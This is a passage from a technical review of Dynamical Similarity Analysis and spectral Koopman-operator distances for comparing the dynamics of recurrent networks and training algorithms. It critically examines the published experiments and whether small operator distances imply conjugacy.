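Delays alone don't help because Procrustes distance then compares the shapes of longer trajectories, which still depend on the shapes of the loops. The failure without delays is probably due to the number of frequencies, since a linear rule needs a separate pair of complex eigenvalues for each one. Activity confined to a few dimensions has room for only a few pairs, and delays add the coordinates needed for more.

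Ostrow and colleagues also tested whether the power spectra of the two networks, which give the strength of each frequency in their activity, were enough to reveal the similarity. The angular Procrustes distance between the spectra was 1.41, close to the maximum of π/2 (about 1.57), so the spectra looked almost unrelated.

The ablation covers only one pair of networks, which were expected to be similar. It shows that both components contribute to recognising a similarity, but it does not show that the full method detects differences, because a measure that gave every pair a low score would have passed the same test.

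## Experiments in which shape and dynamics come apart

A useful measure of dynamics must give low scores to systems that follow the same rule and high scores to systems that don't. Ostrow and colleagues tested whether DSA does both in five experiments. For each experiment, they chose delays and a rank that let the fitted model predict the data well enough without taking too long to compute.

| Experiment | Delays | Rank | DSA | Procrustes distance |
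|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory networks with the same attractors | 75 | 100 | Classifies architecture near chance | Classifies architecture accurately |
| Three decision systems | 100 | 50 | Classifies systems almost perfectly | Does not separate them |
| Ring attractor, deformed | 10 | 1,000 | Stays between 0.05 and 0.12 | Grows with the deformation |
| Ring attractor, cut into a line | 10 | 100 | Jumps shortly before the ring closes | No matching jump |
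| Learning rules, convolutional networks | 4 | 45 | 88.5% accuracy | Not tested |
| Learning rules, small networks | 100 | 500 | 89% accuracy | Not tested |

### Memory networks with the same attractors

In the 3-bit flip-flop task, a network receives occasional pulses of −1 or 1 on three channels and must keep outputting the last pulse on each. Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks of 50 units each on this task, using four architectures, two activation functions, two learning rates and several random seeds. According to Maheswaranathan and colleagues, such networks store the eight possible memories in eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube.

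After training, every network received the same 64 input sequences. A linear classifier accurately identified a network's architecture and activation function from the Procrustes distances. With the DSA scores, its accuracy was close to chance, and the scores were close to zero. Ostrow and colleagues conclude that the networks' dynamics are equivalent.

Chance-level accuracy supports this conclusion only if DSA would have detected a difference had there been one. There is a specific reason for doubt here, because pulses drive the networks, while DSA fits each network as if it were autonomous. Consider a single channel on which a pulse arrives with probability 0.1 at each step, with either sign equally likely. The correct output then changes sign with probability 0.05, so the best linear prediction is

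s(t+1) ≈ 0.95 s(t) − 0.05 s(t) = 0.9 s(t).

Adding delays does not improve the prediction. The fitted eigenvalue of 0.9 suggests a memory that fades within a few dozen steps, although the network would hold its value indefinitely if the pulses stopped. The eigenvalue measures how often pulses arrive, so every network that solves the task will produce it, whatever its mechanism.

In the actual experiment, three principal components explained about 96 per cent of the variance in activity, and the cube of memories lies mainly in them. Much of each fitted operator may therefore describe the output the task requires, which is nearly the same for all 240 networks. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, who developed an input-aware version of DSA, acknowledge that the original DSA does not consider how inputs affect the dynamics.

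Different inputs can also produce differences in measured dynamics. *Identifying task-specific dynamics in recurrent neural networks using Dynamical Similarity Analysis* (Ghalambor, Fakharian and colleagues, 2024) applied DSA to five kinds of network on six tasks. Most pairs of tasks were linearly separable even before training, when only the networks' inputs differed. Training made some pairs easier to separate and others harder.

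A better test of the flip-flop result would include networks that solve the task in another way. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, train such networks. They first train an ordinary network, then a second one with a penalty that increases with how well a linear map of its activity predicts the first network's activity. The penalty ignores the part of the activity that produces the output, since the two networks must agree there. The resulting networks store all three bits without fixed-point attractors. If DSA separated them from ordinary networks on the same inputs, its low scores among the 240 would be much stronger evidence of equivalence.

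### Decision systems with matched averages

The second experiment tests whether DSA can detect a difference that is not visible in average trajectories. It uses noisy two-dimensional versions of the three evidence integrators described earlier, adapted from work by Galgali, Sahani and Mante. The first has two attractors, the second a line attractor and the third a single stable fixed point. Ostrow and colleagues adjusted the inputs to the second and third systems at every step so that their average trajectories exactly matched those of the first.

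This adjustment leaves the noise within single trials untouched. Let e be the difference between one trial and the average. In the second and third systems it follows

e(t+1) = (I + 0.01A) e(t) + noise,

where A is the system's own matrix. With the line attractor, a deviation along the line persists, and the other independent component shrinks by 1 per cent per step. With the single fixed point, the two components shrink by 0.5 and 1 per cent. After 100 steps, the slower one retains about 61 per cent of its size. In the system with two attractors, deviations along the decision axis shrink by roughly 8 to 14 per cent per step near either attractor.

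Ostrow and colleagues computed DSA from single trials, which contain these deviations, using 200 trials from each network and 100 networks of each type. A linear classifier identified the type almost perfectly from the DSA scores. They computed Procrustes distance only from the average trajectories, which they had made identical, so it could not distinguish the types. A trajectory distance that takes the noise into account would have been a fairer comparison.

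The classification was also easier than one would expect from the number of networks. Ostrow and colleagues describe the parameters as random for every network, but in their equations only the system with two attractors has random parameters. If the equations are complete, all the line-attractor networks share one matrix, and so do all the networks with a single fixed point. The number of comparisons is also unclear, because they report 5,000, but 300 networks form 44,850 pairs and 100 networks form 4,950.

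### Bending a ring and cutting it

The next two experiments use a model of the brain's head-direction system. Its neurons form a ring, and a local bump of activity marks the current direction. In the first, a constant input moves the bump around the ring at a roughly constant speed. Ostrow and colleagues then transform each neuron's activity s into

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−βs)).

Raising β from 0.1 to 4 narrows the bump and bends the ring out of its plane. The transformation is continuous and reversible, so the deformed activity is exactly conjugate to the original. Procrustes distance from the β = 0.1 recording grew with β, while DSA distance from it stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. Ostrow and colleagues attribute the remaining DSA distance to approximation or numerical error.

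This is good evidence that DSA tolerates a nonlinear change of coordinates, at least for this kind of motion, but weaker evidence that it recognises a ring attractor. When the bump circles at constant speed, the activity is periodic, and the transformation changes the strengths of its frequencies but not the frequencies. Whitening then removes most of the differences in strength. An oscillator with the same period could therefore produce nearly the same fitted operator, although it has no ring of fixed points. The two would differ clearly only after the input stopped, when the bump would stay in place and the oscillator would keep oscillating.

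The second experiment changes the attractor itself. Ostrow and colleagues remove c neighbouring neurons from the ring and define

α = 1 − c/l,

where l is the greatest distance over which two neurons can connect. At α = 1 the ring is complete. At α = 0 the gap is as wide as the longest connection, so the network is a line with two ends. The input has a fixed strength but switches direction at random, which prevents the bump from getting stuck at one end.

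The DSA distance from the network at α = 0 stayed close to 0 over most of the range, then jumped almost to π/2 at about α = 0.9. Behrad and colleagues repeated both ring experiments in 2025 with DSA and the three fastDSA solvers. All four methods were again insensitive to the deformation, but in the cutting experiment their distances rose at around α = 0.7. Ostrow and Fiete co-wrote both papers, so the repetition is not independent.

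If DSA measured only topology, the jump would come at α = 1, since any gap turns the ring into a line. Ostrow and colleagues expected it slightly earlier because the data are noisy. This is reasonable, since connections still bridge a narrow gap and a noisy bump may cross it. A rise at 0.7 is harder to explain as a small shift, and it suggests that the threshold depends on the details of the simulation and the fit.

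The jump is also so large that it probably reflects noise or fast fluctuations as well as the change from line to ring. An angle near π/2 means that the dot product of the two matrices is close to zero even after the best rotation found. If most of the 100 retained coordinates changed little from one step to the next, both matrices would be close to the identity and the angle would be small, whatever attractors the networks had. At least one matrix must therefore be far from the identity in many coordinates, but describing the position of a bump on a ring requires only two.

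### Telling learning rules apart

Training is also a dynamical process, in which the state changes from one epoch to the next. Ostrow and colleagues used DSA to compare networks trained with different learning rules. (Redman and colleagues had earlier compared training by the eigenvalues of fitted operators.)

Ostrow and colleagues' first dataset contains 21 summary statistics of the weights and activity of convolutional networks, recorded throughout training under four learning rules. Adam and stochastic gradient descent with momentum are standard gradient methods. Feedback alignment and information alignment replace part of the usual gradient calculation with something more biologically plausible. For each task, they drew 50 datasets of randomly selected training runs and fitted operators to them. A linear classifier identified the rule from the DSA scores with 88.5 per cent accuracy, and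 averaged 81 per cent over a wide range of settings. A linear classifier in the study that produced the data had reached about 55 per cent.

The second dataset came from three-layer networks with 100 hidden units, which learned a regression task by gradient descent, Hebbian learning or one of two forms of feedback alignment. Accuracy in classifying the networks by learning rule was 89 per cent with 50 networks per rule, and averaged about 80 per cent over other settings. Ostrow and colleagues calculated these figures after merging the two forms of feedback alignment, which DSA had placed in one cluster, into a single class.

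These results show that DSA does not give every pair of systems a low score. The improvement from 55 to 88.5 per cent is less informative, because an operator fitted to many runs averages out some of the variation between them, which makes classification easier. If the random selections overlapped, the classifier's training and test examples also shared some runs. The experiment also had no shape measure for comparison, so it cannot show that the improvement comes from dynamics.

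### Tasks with several solutions

DSA's developers designed all five experiments, so its use by other researchers is a valuable check. The most useful tasks are ones that networks solve in several ways. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (Turner et al., 2021) found qualitatively different solutions even among networks with identical hyperparameters.

In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic*, Murray (2025) trained networks of 100 units that received three numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, as brief pulses within one second. The network had to output 1 if the sum was divisible by 3 and −1 otherwise. Some networks solved this with an oscillation whose phase shifted by a nearly constant amount with each number. At the end of a trial, the phase fell into one of three clusters, which gave the sum's remainder after division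 by 3.

Other networks used fixed points, which formed a hexagon in one network, a lattice in another and a line in a third. A fourth oscillated rapidly in a star-shaped pattern and ended in nine clusters instead of three. Murray compared 90 networks with DSA and plotted the scores in two dimensions, where the phase-based solution occupied a distinct region.

The map is consistent with DSA separating the networks by mechanism, but other differences between them could contribute. Their time constants ranged from 20 to 200 milliseconds, and each time step was 20 milliseconds. Without input, an isolated unit with the shortest time constant loses all its activity in one step, while a unit with the longest keeps 90 per cent. This difference in decay could affect the fitted operators even if two networks used the same strategy. Murray also varied the noise and the activation function. The study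 did not compare DSA with a shape measure. The named solutions are individual examples, so they do not show how reliably DSA would sort all 90 networks by mechanism.

Qian and Pehlevan compared DSA with a shape measure on context-dependent integration, in which a network receives two noisy signals and must add up only the one that a cue selects. They trained 40 ordinary networks, with ten random seeds at each of four initial weight scales. All 40 formed two line attractors, one for each context. The alternative networks, trained with the similarity penalty, produced oscillating activity instead.

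DSA placed the alternative networks much further from the ordinary ones than the ordinary ones were from each other. Linear predictivity, which measures how well a linear map of one network's activity predicts another's, also separated the two groups. The two measures agree partly because the training penalised linear predictivity.

More surprisingly, DSA grouped the ordinary networks to some extent by the scale of their initial weights, even though linear predictivity among them was nearly perfect and they shared one arrangement of fixed points. DSA therefore detected differences that a shape measure barely detected, and these were not differences in the type of attractor. This reverses the result of the flip-flop experiment, where a shape measure detected differences that DSA did not.

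### How computations develop in training

In *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs*, Guilhot and colleagues looked for a test in which the correct order of the distances is known in advance. They used a task in which a network receives two noisy stimuli and, after a delay, chooses the weaker one. Simpler tasks involve only parts of this task, such as choosing the weaker stimulus without a delay. Driscoll and colleagues had found that networks reuse dynamics learned on such parts.

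The reference networks learned the full task without restrictions. Other networks first practised all or some of the parts and then learned the full task, usually with only the input weights left trainable. Guilhot and colleagues expected full practice to bring a network closest to the reference, followed by partial practice and then no training. They trained 72 networks per condition and compared only those with matching hyperparameters.

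DSA gave the expected order. After correction for multiple comparisons, the distances for full practice differed from those for no training (p = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) and for partial practice (p = 0.016). CKA and Procrustes distance detected neither difference, with p-values of at least 0.71. The difference between full and partial practice is less secure than the combined result suggests, because it was significant for gated networks (p = 0.046) but not for plain ones (p = 0.22).

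Guilhot and colleagues also examined whether networks with more similar dynamics had more similar accuracy. They compared each network with its reference in six periods of training, which gave 3,456 pairs. Pairs with a larger gap in accuracy tended to have a larger DSA distance, but this relationship explained only about 12 per cent of the variation. For CKA and Procrustes distance, the relationship was slightly negative and explained about 1 per cent. The p-value for DSA, 3.3 × 10⁻⁴⁷, probably overstates the evidence because the same networks appear in several pairs.

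In simpler tests, DSA, Procrustes distance and CKA largely agreed. All three distinguished trajectories of the Lorenz system with one stable fixed point, two stable ones or two unstable ones, though DSA separated them by the widest margin. Under all three measures, the distance between two networks also fell as they shared more of their training tasks. Task overlap explained 52 per cent of the variation in distance for DSA, 40 for Procrustes and 30 for CKA.

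DSA had a small advantage when Guilhot and colleagues added different noise to two copies of one Lorenz trajectory. As they reduced the noise, the DSA distance changed by 0.017, compared with 0.039 for Procrustes distance and 0.045 for CKA. But they had chosen the DSA settings for good performance on these same tests, and the other two measures have no such settings. Their comparison of practice conditions is fairer because they kept the settings fixed there.

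The pattern reversed for Mamba, a sequence model whose hidden state also evolves from step to step. CKA and Procrustes distance distinguished untrained models from those with full practice (p around 10⁻²⁶), but DSA did not (p = 0.75). Guilhot and colleagues suggest that Mamba's initial dynamics are already rich enough for simple tasks, so training mainly changes how later layers read the hidden state.

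As with the flip-flop networks, this inference depends on whether DSA could have detected a difference. DSA did separate the models that had learned the full task only through their input weights from the other groups, which is some evidence that it could. This shows that DSA is sensitive to one kind of change, but the shape measures may still have detected a change in dynamics that it missed.

### Variation across networks trained on one task

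In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) used DSA to measure how much solutions vary. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: the flip-flop, comparing two pulses across a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from its velocity. For each condition, they averaged the DSA distance over all pairs of 50 independently trained networks. They kept the DSA settings fixed within each task and compared trajectories from the same network to measure the distance when the dynamics are identical.

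Making tasks more complex by adding input and output channels reduced the average DSA distance between networks in all four tasks. It also increased the distance between the networks' weights, even after matching units as closely as possible. Larger networks and structural regularisation reduced both distances. SVCCA, a version of CCA that first reduces the activity to its main components, did not show the same pattern as DSA.

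One possible explanation is that harder tasks leave fewer workable dynamics. Another is that networks with more channels must produce more of the same output, which would lower DSA distances even if their mechanisms varied just as much. Behaviour provides some independent support for the first explanation. When Huang and colleagues doubled the length of the trials, or of the delay in the comparison task, networks trained on more complex tasks also varied less in their errors.

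They also lengthened the delay during training on the comparison task, which makes the task harder without adding output channels. The average DSA distance fell again. Shared output channels cannot explain that result, although the longer delay also means that every network spends more time in each recording holding a value.

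## Distances between spectra

Much of DSA's computing time goes to searching for the rotation that best aligns two fitted matrices, and the search can stop at the wrong alignment. Comparing only the eigenvalues avoids the search, because eigenvalues do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Each system is represented by a set of points in the complex plane, and the distance between two systems is how far the points in one set must move to match the other.

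### Moving one set of eigenvalues onto another

Suppose the first operator has eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_r, the second has μ₁ to μ_r, and each eigenvalue has weight 1/r. The Wasserstein distance of order p is

W_p = min [ (1/r) Σᵢ |λᵢ − μ_σ(i)|ᵖ ]^(1/p) over all pairings σ.

Suppose one spectrum has the values 0.9 and 0.6, and the other has 0.7 and 0.2. Pairing 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.6 with 0.2 gives an average distance of 0.3. The other pairing gives 0.4, even though it matches the two closest values, 0.6 and 0.7, so W₁ = 0.3. With p = 2, the first pairing gives √((0.04 + 0.16)/2) ≈ 0.32. For longer lists, standard assignment algorithms find the exact minimum without trying every pairing.

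If the lists differ in length, an eigenvalue can split its weight among several targets. We then minimise Σ P_ij |λᵢ − μⱼ|ᵖ, where P_ij is the weight moved from λᵢ to μⱼ, and take the p-th root. For example, the first two-unit network has eigenvalues 0.3 and 0.9, and its reduced rule d → 0.9d has only 0.9. Half the weight must move by 0.6, so W₁ is 0.3 even though the network is semiconjugate to the reduced rule.

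The distance is unchanged by any invertible linear change of coordinates, including shears, which a search over rotations cannot undo. It also satisfies the triangle inequality. The exact DSA score does too, although Kamiya, Kitazono and Oizumi (2024), in *Koopman Operator Based Dynamical Similarity Analysis for Data-driven Quantification of Distance*, list failure to satisfy the inequality among DSA's problems. A DSA score from an incomplete search may not satisfy it.

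Spectral distances ignore eigenvectors, so they can be zero for different systems, which makes them pseudometrics. For example, the matrices P = diag(0.9, 0.5) and R, with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.5), have a spectral distance of 0, although a pulse can grow before it decays under R and never grows under P. For symmetric matrices, DSA's score also depends only on the eigenvalues, so a spectral distance loses no information relative to DSA.

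### Comparing how networks train

Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, applied this comparison to training. The state is now the list of a network's weights, and the learning algorithm is the rule that updates them. Loss curves are a poor basis for comparison because they also depend on the initial weights and the number of units. Weight trajectories are a poor basis too, because renumbering the hidden units moves a trajectory to a different part of weight space without changing how the network learns. Koopman eigenvalues avoid this second problem because renumbering does not change them.

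Redman and colleagues state that two maps near a stable fixed point are topologically conjugate if and only if their Koopman eigenvalues agree, and the method relies on this theorem. The maps x → 0.5x and x → 0.8x conflict with the theorem as worded, because they are conjugate but have different eigenvalues on polynomial observables. The "only if" half needs a smoother kind of conjugacy or a suitable restriction on the observables. The "if" half also fails for some systems, which share a spectrum without being conjugate.

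Redman and colleagues first compared online mirror descent and online gradient descent, two optimizers known to be conjugate, meaning that a nonlinear change of variables turns one into the other. They ran both from many starting points on a sum of tangent functions and estimated the eigenvalues with delays. Both spectra were real and positive and overlapped heavily. The bisection method, which is not conjugate to either optimizer, had complex eigenvalues.

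To judge the distances, they shuffled eigenvalues at random between two algorithms and recomputed the distance. The shuffled distance was at least as large as the real one in 25 per cent of shuffles for the two conjugate optimizers, and in none when either was compared with bisection. The two optimizers were already known to be equivalent, so the result is a useful check on the method, although failing to detect a difference would not normally establish equivalence.

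Redman and colleagues then trained networks with one hidden layer of 5, 10 or 40 units to recognise handwritten digits, using 25 networks at each width. The spectra for 5 and 40 units did not overlap, while those for 10 units were closer to those for 40. They conclude that narrow and wide networks have non-conjugate training dynamics, and that the dynamics at widths 10 and 40 may be conjugate.

The first conclusion did not strictly need an experiment, because networks of different widths have different numbers of weights and a homeomorphism cannot change the number of dimensions. For the same reason, the full dynamics at widths 10 and 40 cannot be conjugate. The experiment is more informative about timescales. The main rates of change during training differ sharply between 5 and 40 units, and much of that difference is already present at 10 units.

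Redman and colleagues also report conjugate dynamics across random initializations of fully connected networks, and use the method to characterize the early phase of training in convolutional networks. They found non-conjugate dynamics between transformers that did and did not undergo grokking, in which performance on new examples improves long after the model has fitted its training data.

### Two systems with the same eigenvalues

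Behrad and colleagues designed a test to expose the loss of eigenvectors. Their two systems are

A: dx/dt = −αx + εxy, dy/dt = −βy − εx²
B: dx/dt = −μx + κy − εx², dy/dt = κx − μy − εy²,

where ε is small. Setting μ = (α + β)/2 and choosing κ suitably gives both systems the eigenvalues −α and −β at the origin. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for instance, μ is 0.7 and κ is 0.3. The eigenvectors of A lie along the axes, and those of B along the diagonals.

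Behrad and colleagues simulated both systems from 20 starting points near the origin and compared the recordings using fastDSA and using kernel DMD followed by a Wasserstein distance on the spectra. All three fastDSA solvers separated A from B, but the kernel method had difficulty separating them. FastDSA kept this advantage over a range of simulation settings. The kernel method also responded less to the closing of the ring in the ring-cutting experiment, especially with added noise.

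The equations do not support Behrad and colleagues' explanation that the difference comes from the eigenvectors. The two linear parts are symmetric and have the same eigenvalues, so a 45-degree rotation turns one into the other, and DSA ignores rotations. The difference must come from the ε terms or from how the fit depends on which states the simulations visited.

The kernel method's answer is not clearly wrong either. Philip Hartman proved that a smooth system in the plane can be made linear near an attracting fixed point by a change of coordinates that is differentiable in both directions. A and B are therefore smoothly conjugate near the origin. fastDSA is the better choice here for telling the two flows apart, but a test for conjugacy should give a distance of zero. P and R illustrate the loss of eigenvectors better, because no rotation aligns them.

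### Pairing each eigenvalue with its eigenspace

Germain and colleagues' Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein metric restores the missing information by taking account of both the right and left eigenvectors of a matrix. A right eigenvector is a pattern that grows or decays as a unit, and the corresponding left eigenvector gives how much of that pattern a state contains. In R, the right eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0.9 is (1, 0), as in P, but the left eigenvector is (1, 2.5) instead of (1, 0).

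It first converts each eigenvalue to a rate λ in continuous time, so that the sampling frequency doesn't matter. It then represents a system as a set of pairs (λⱼ, Vⱼ), where Vⱼ is the space spanned by the products of the right and left eigenfunctions for that eigenvalue. (The set of such subspaces is a Grassmann manifold, hence the name.) Each pair has a weight proportional to the eigenvalue's multiplicity. The cost of moving one pair onto another is

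η |λ − λ′| + (1 − η) ‖Π_V − Π_V′‖,

where Π_V is the orthogonal projection onto V, and η, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between rates and eigenspaces. The metric is the Wasserstein distance with this cost in place of the distance between eigenvalues.

With one time step as the unit of time and p = 1, the distance between P and Q = diag(0.5, 0.9) is the smaller of two values. Matching equal eigenvalues pairs perpendicular eigenspaces and gives (1 − η)√2. Matching equal eigenspaces pairs different rates and gives η · |ln 0.9 − ln 0.5| = 0.588η. At η = 0.5 these values are 0.71 and 0.29, so the distance is 0.29. Above η ≈ 0.71, matching equal eigenvalues gives the smaller value.

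DSA and the plain spectral distance both give 0 for this pair, because P and Q are the same system with its units numbered differently. Germain and colleagues' metric is zero only when the operators are identical, and their theory assumes that all systems share a state space and a space of observables, so the metric suits repeated recordings from the same sensors. Using it on two networks whose units don't correspond would first require putting them in common coordinates, which brings back the alignment problem.

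The proof that this is a true metric covers operators of limited rank with a full set of eigenvectors, and Germain and colleagues say that it extends to others. They also bound the error in the distance when both operators come from n samples. With high probability, and up to a constant, the error is at most

n^(−(s − 1) / (2(s + c))).

Here s ranges from 1 to 2 and is larger when the chosen observables suit the operator better, while c ranges from 0 to 1 and is smaller when a few directions hold most of the variation in those observables. In the best case, s = 2 and c = 0, the error bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. At s = 1 the bound does not shrink as n grows. The theorem assumes independent samples, but successive points of one recording are not independent. The bound's constant also grows when eigenvalues lie close together, because their eigenspaces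 are then hard to separate.

Germain and colleagues simulated a reference system that summed oscillations at 0.5 and 1 hertz, then varied the second oscillation's frequency, decay rate or waveform. Their metric grew almost linearly with these changes. The other distances tended to level off, and the eigenvalue-only distance rose and fell even as the frequency moved steadily away from its reference value. The eigenvalue-only distance also changed with the sampling rate, but converting the eigenvalues to continuous-time rates should fix this without using eigenspaces.

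In the main experiment, Germain and colleagues classified time series from 14 public datasets. They fitted an operator to each series and assigned the series the most common class among its nearest neighbours. The table gives the mean accuracy, in per cent, for six of the datasets. The version based on eigenspaces weights each eigenspace by the size of its eigenvalue.

| Dataset | Classes | Eigenvalues | Eigenspaces | Both |
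|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicMotions | 4 | 35 | 80 | 93 |
| Cricket | 12 | 11 | 63 | 85 |
| Epilepsy | 4 | 34 | 78 | 93 |
| Handwriting | 26 | 5 | 21 | 42 |
| NATOPS | 6 | 41 | 74 | 77 |
| FingerMovements | 2 | 51 | 51 | 57 |

The combined metric had the highest mean accuracy on all 14 datasets, though sometimes by a small margin. On NATOPS, for example, subtracting one operator from the other and measuring the size of the result gave 76 per cent accuracy. Using eigenvalues alone gave accuracy close to chance on several datasets.

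This is strong evidence that eigenspaces carry useful information when the coordinates are shared. In each of these datasets, a given channel measures the same thing in every series, so an eigenvector's direction can show which sensor moved. Unit 7 in one network does not correspond to unit 7 in another, so the accuracy gained from eigenspaces here may not carry over to comparisons between networks.

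The metric also provides a way to average systems. Averaging two matrices entry by entry distorts oscillations. For example, the average of rotations by 30 and 90 degrees in the same plane is a rotation by 60 degrees that also multiplies the state's length by 0.87 at every step. Germain and colleagues saw this excess damping when they averaged two oscillating systems directly. Averages under their metric had frequencies and decay rates between those of the two systems.

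### Timescales and older distances

Slow processes have eigenvalues that lie close together in the complex plane. In a recording sampled every millisecond, decays with time constants of 100 milliseconds and 1 second have eigenvalues of 0.990 and 0.999, while decays with time constants of 2 and 3 milliseconds have eigenvalues of 0.607 and 0.717. The second gap is about 12 times larger under a Wasserstein distance, although the first is far more important for a network that must hold a memory.

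Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) consider existing similarity measures severely limited for systems whose nonlinear behaviour spans several timescales. Their method, *KoopSTD*, separates these timescales explicitly when it approximates the Koopman spectrum. It also uses spectral residuals, as residual DMD does, to deal with spurious eigenvalues.

Control theorists and signal-processing researchers had compared linear systems long before these methods. In 2000 Richard Martin proposed a distance between linear time-series models based on the cepstrum, which is the Fourier transform of the logarithm of the power spectrum. For two one-variable models driven by noise, x(t+1) = ax(t) + noise and the same with b, it reduces to

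d² = ln [ (1 − ab)² / ((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ].

Under Martin's distance, eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5 are 0.87 apart, while 0.99 and 0.9 are 1.07 apart. It therefore gives more weight to differences between slow processes than the Wasserstein distance does. But it becomes infinite as one eigenvalue approaches 1, so a perfect integrator would be infinitely far from every leaky one. In Germain and colleagues' classification experiment, Martin's distance could not be computed for 6 of the 14 datasets and ranked last overall.

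Binet-Cauchy kernels, which S. V. N. Vishwanathan and colleagues introduced for dynamical systems in 2007, compare the trajectories of two systems. Their scores depend on where the trajectories start, but later versions for linear systems remove this dependence. Keisuke Fujii and colleagues extended the kernels to nonlinear systems through the Koopman operator and applied them to plays in team sports.

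DSA's orthogonal alignment also has a precursor in earlier work on linear systems. Glaz notes that this work restricted the search to orthogonal matrices to save computation and did not consider topological conjugacy or complex transformations. Germain and colleagues describe Glaz's own pseudometrics as allowing broader classes of transformation. Complex transformations matter for oscillating systems. In the earlier example of two normal matrices, searching over unitary matrices, the complex counterpart of orthogonal ones, would close the gap between the DSA score and the Wasserstein distance.

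## Whether a small operator distance shows that two systems are conjugate

Ostrow and colleagues claim that DSA quantifies how far two systems are from being conjugate. Behrad and colleagues likewise assume that an approximately orthogonal change of coordinates aligns the operators of equivalent systems. If the claim holds, a score near zero is evidence that two networks follow the same rule up to a renaming of states, and a high score is evidence that they do not. Godara and colleagues reject both inferences, arguing that orthogonal alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for conjugacy.

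### The argument for the claim

The argument goes from conjugacy to a small distance, and also from a small distance to conjugacy. The first direction relies on the theorem that conjugate systems have the same Koopman eigenvalues, which Ostrow and colleagues take from *Applied Koopmanism* (Budišić, Mohr and Mezić, 2012). If the fitted matrices have the same eigenvalues and each has perpendicular eigenvectors, their DSA score is 0.

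We first consider the converse for systems that settle to a single fixed point. Koopman eigenfunctions typically provide coordinates in which such a system is linear throughout the fixed point's basin, the set of states that lead to it. Two linear systems with the same eigenvalues, each with a full set of eigenvectors, are related by a linear change of coordinates. We can therefore map the first system to its linear form, then to the linear form of the second, and then to the second system. Each map is a conjugacy, so their composition is too.

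Equal eigenvalues guarantee a score of 0 only when the operators have orthogonal eigenvectors, which fitted operators rarely do. The argument that a score of 0 implies conjugacy covers one basin of attraction at a time, so it does not apply directly to a network that stores several memories. It also assumes that the matching eigenvalues belong to the linear coordinates and not to products of those coordinates.

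An example shows why products matter. Let one system be x → 0.9x on a line, with x and x² as its observables. Let the other be (x, y) → (0.9x, 0.81y) in the plane, with x and y as its observables. Both lists are closed under the dynamics, and both give the matrix diag(0.9, 0.81), so the distance is exactly 0. But the systems are not conjugate, because no homeomorphism maps a line onto a plane.

### A relabelling must preserve products

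The alignment in this example pairs x² with y. No relabelling could do that, because relabelling the states before measuring them preserves products of observables:

(C_h(uv))(x) = u(h(x)) · v(h(x)) = (C_h u)(x) · (C_h v)(x).

On the line, the second observable is the square of the first, so it would have to remain so after any relabelling, whereas in the plane y is independent of x.

Godara and colleagues point out that rotations generally break this rule, and illustrate it with two functions on the interval from −1 to 1:

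e₁ = 1/√2 and e₂ = √(3/2) · x.

These are orthonormal, so the operator U that swaps them is orthogonal. Since e₁ is constant, the product e₁e₂ is e₂/√2, and U turns it into e₁/√2, which equals ½ everywhere. But multiplying Ue₁ by Ue₂ gives e₂e₁, which is about 0.87x. The two results differ, so U does not come from a relabelling. The only orthogonal matrices on this pair of functions that do come from relabellings are the identity and the reflection x → −x, while DSA searches a continuum of orthogonal matrices.

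The swap shows that DSA confuses two systems only if the swap also aligns their operators, as the identity matrix does for the line and the plane. A longer list of observables would reveal the difference between the line and the plane, because the plane has two independent observables with eigenvalue 0.81 (y and x²), while the line has only one.

### Two symbols and three

Sometimes even a complete list is not enough. The states of a two-symbol Bernoulli shift are all sequences of 0s and 1s that extend endlessly in both directions, with each symbol chosen independently and with equal probability. The rule shifts the whole sequence by one place. There is also a version with three symbols.

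To find the Koopman operator of the two-symbol shift, let sₙ be 1 or −1 depending on the symbol in place n. The constant function and all products over finitely many places, such as s₀, s₀s₁ and s₀s₃s₄, form an orthonormal basis for the observables. The operator shifts each product by one place, so s₀s₁ becomes s₁s₂, which in turn becomes s₂s₃. The non-constant products therefore form endless chains.

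With three symbols, each place needs two functions instead of one. This gives more products, but the number of chains is still countably infinite, so we can pair the chains of one system with those of the other. The pairing defines a unitary operator that turns one Koopman operator exactly into the other. A unitary operator is the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a rotation.

The shifts are nevertheless not conjugate, because a conjugacy preserves the number of states that repeat after n steps. The two-symbol shift has 2ⁿ such states and the three-symbol shift has 3ⁿ. Godara and colleagues add that attaching the contraction y → y/2 to both shifts gives similar examples that do not preserve a probability distribution.

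DSA would fail here too. If we record the symbol at one position as a number, each shift produces a series of independent random numbers. With unlimited data, whitened delay models of the two series have the same matrix, so the DSA score is 0.

Mathematicians have known since the 1940s that two systems can have matching Koopman operators without being isomorphic. An isomorphism here is a one-to-one correspondence between states that preserves probabilities. It may ignore a set of states with probability zero and need not be continuous. *On the history of the isomorphism problem of dynamical systems* (Rédei and Werndl, 2011) traces the question to John von Neumann. In 1932 he proved that two ergodic systems are isomorphic if their Koopman operators have the same eigenvalues and each operator's eigenfunctions form a complete set. He expected the result to hold more widely, but in a 1941 letter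 to Stanislaw Ulam he sketched a counterexample.

In the late 1950s Andrey Kolmogorov found counterexamples whose only eigenfunctions are constants. He proved that isomorphic systems have equal entropy. The two shifts have entropies ln 2 and ln 3, so they are not isomorphic. Rédei and Werndl also describe Choksi's 1965 result that von Neumann's theorem fails for non-ergodic systems, even if their eigenfunctions form a complete list.

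This history suggests that DSA is most reliable for systems covered by von Neumann's theorem, such as a point that circles a ring at constant speed and never returns exactly to its starting point. DSA did well on motion close to this when its developers deformed a ring attractor. The theorem does not cover chaotic networks, and it does not cover networks with several attractors because they are not ergodic when left undisturbed.

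### Relabellings that no rotation reproduces

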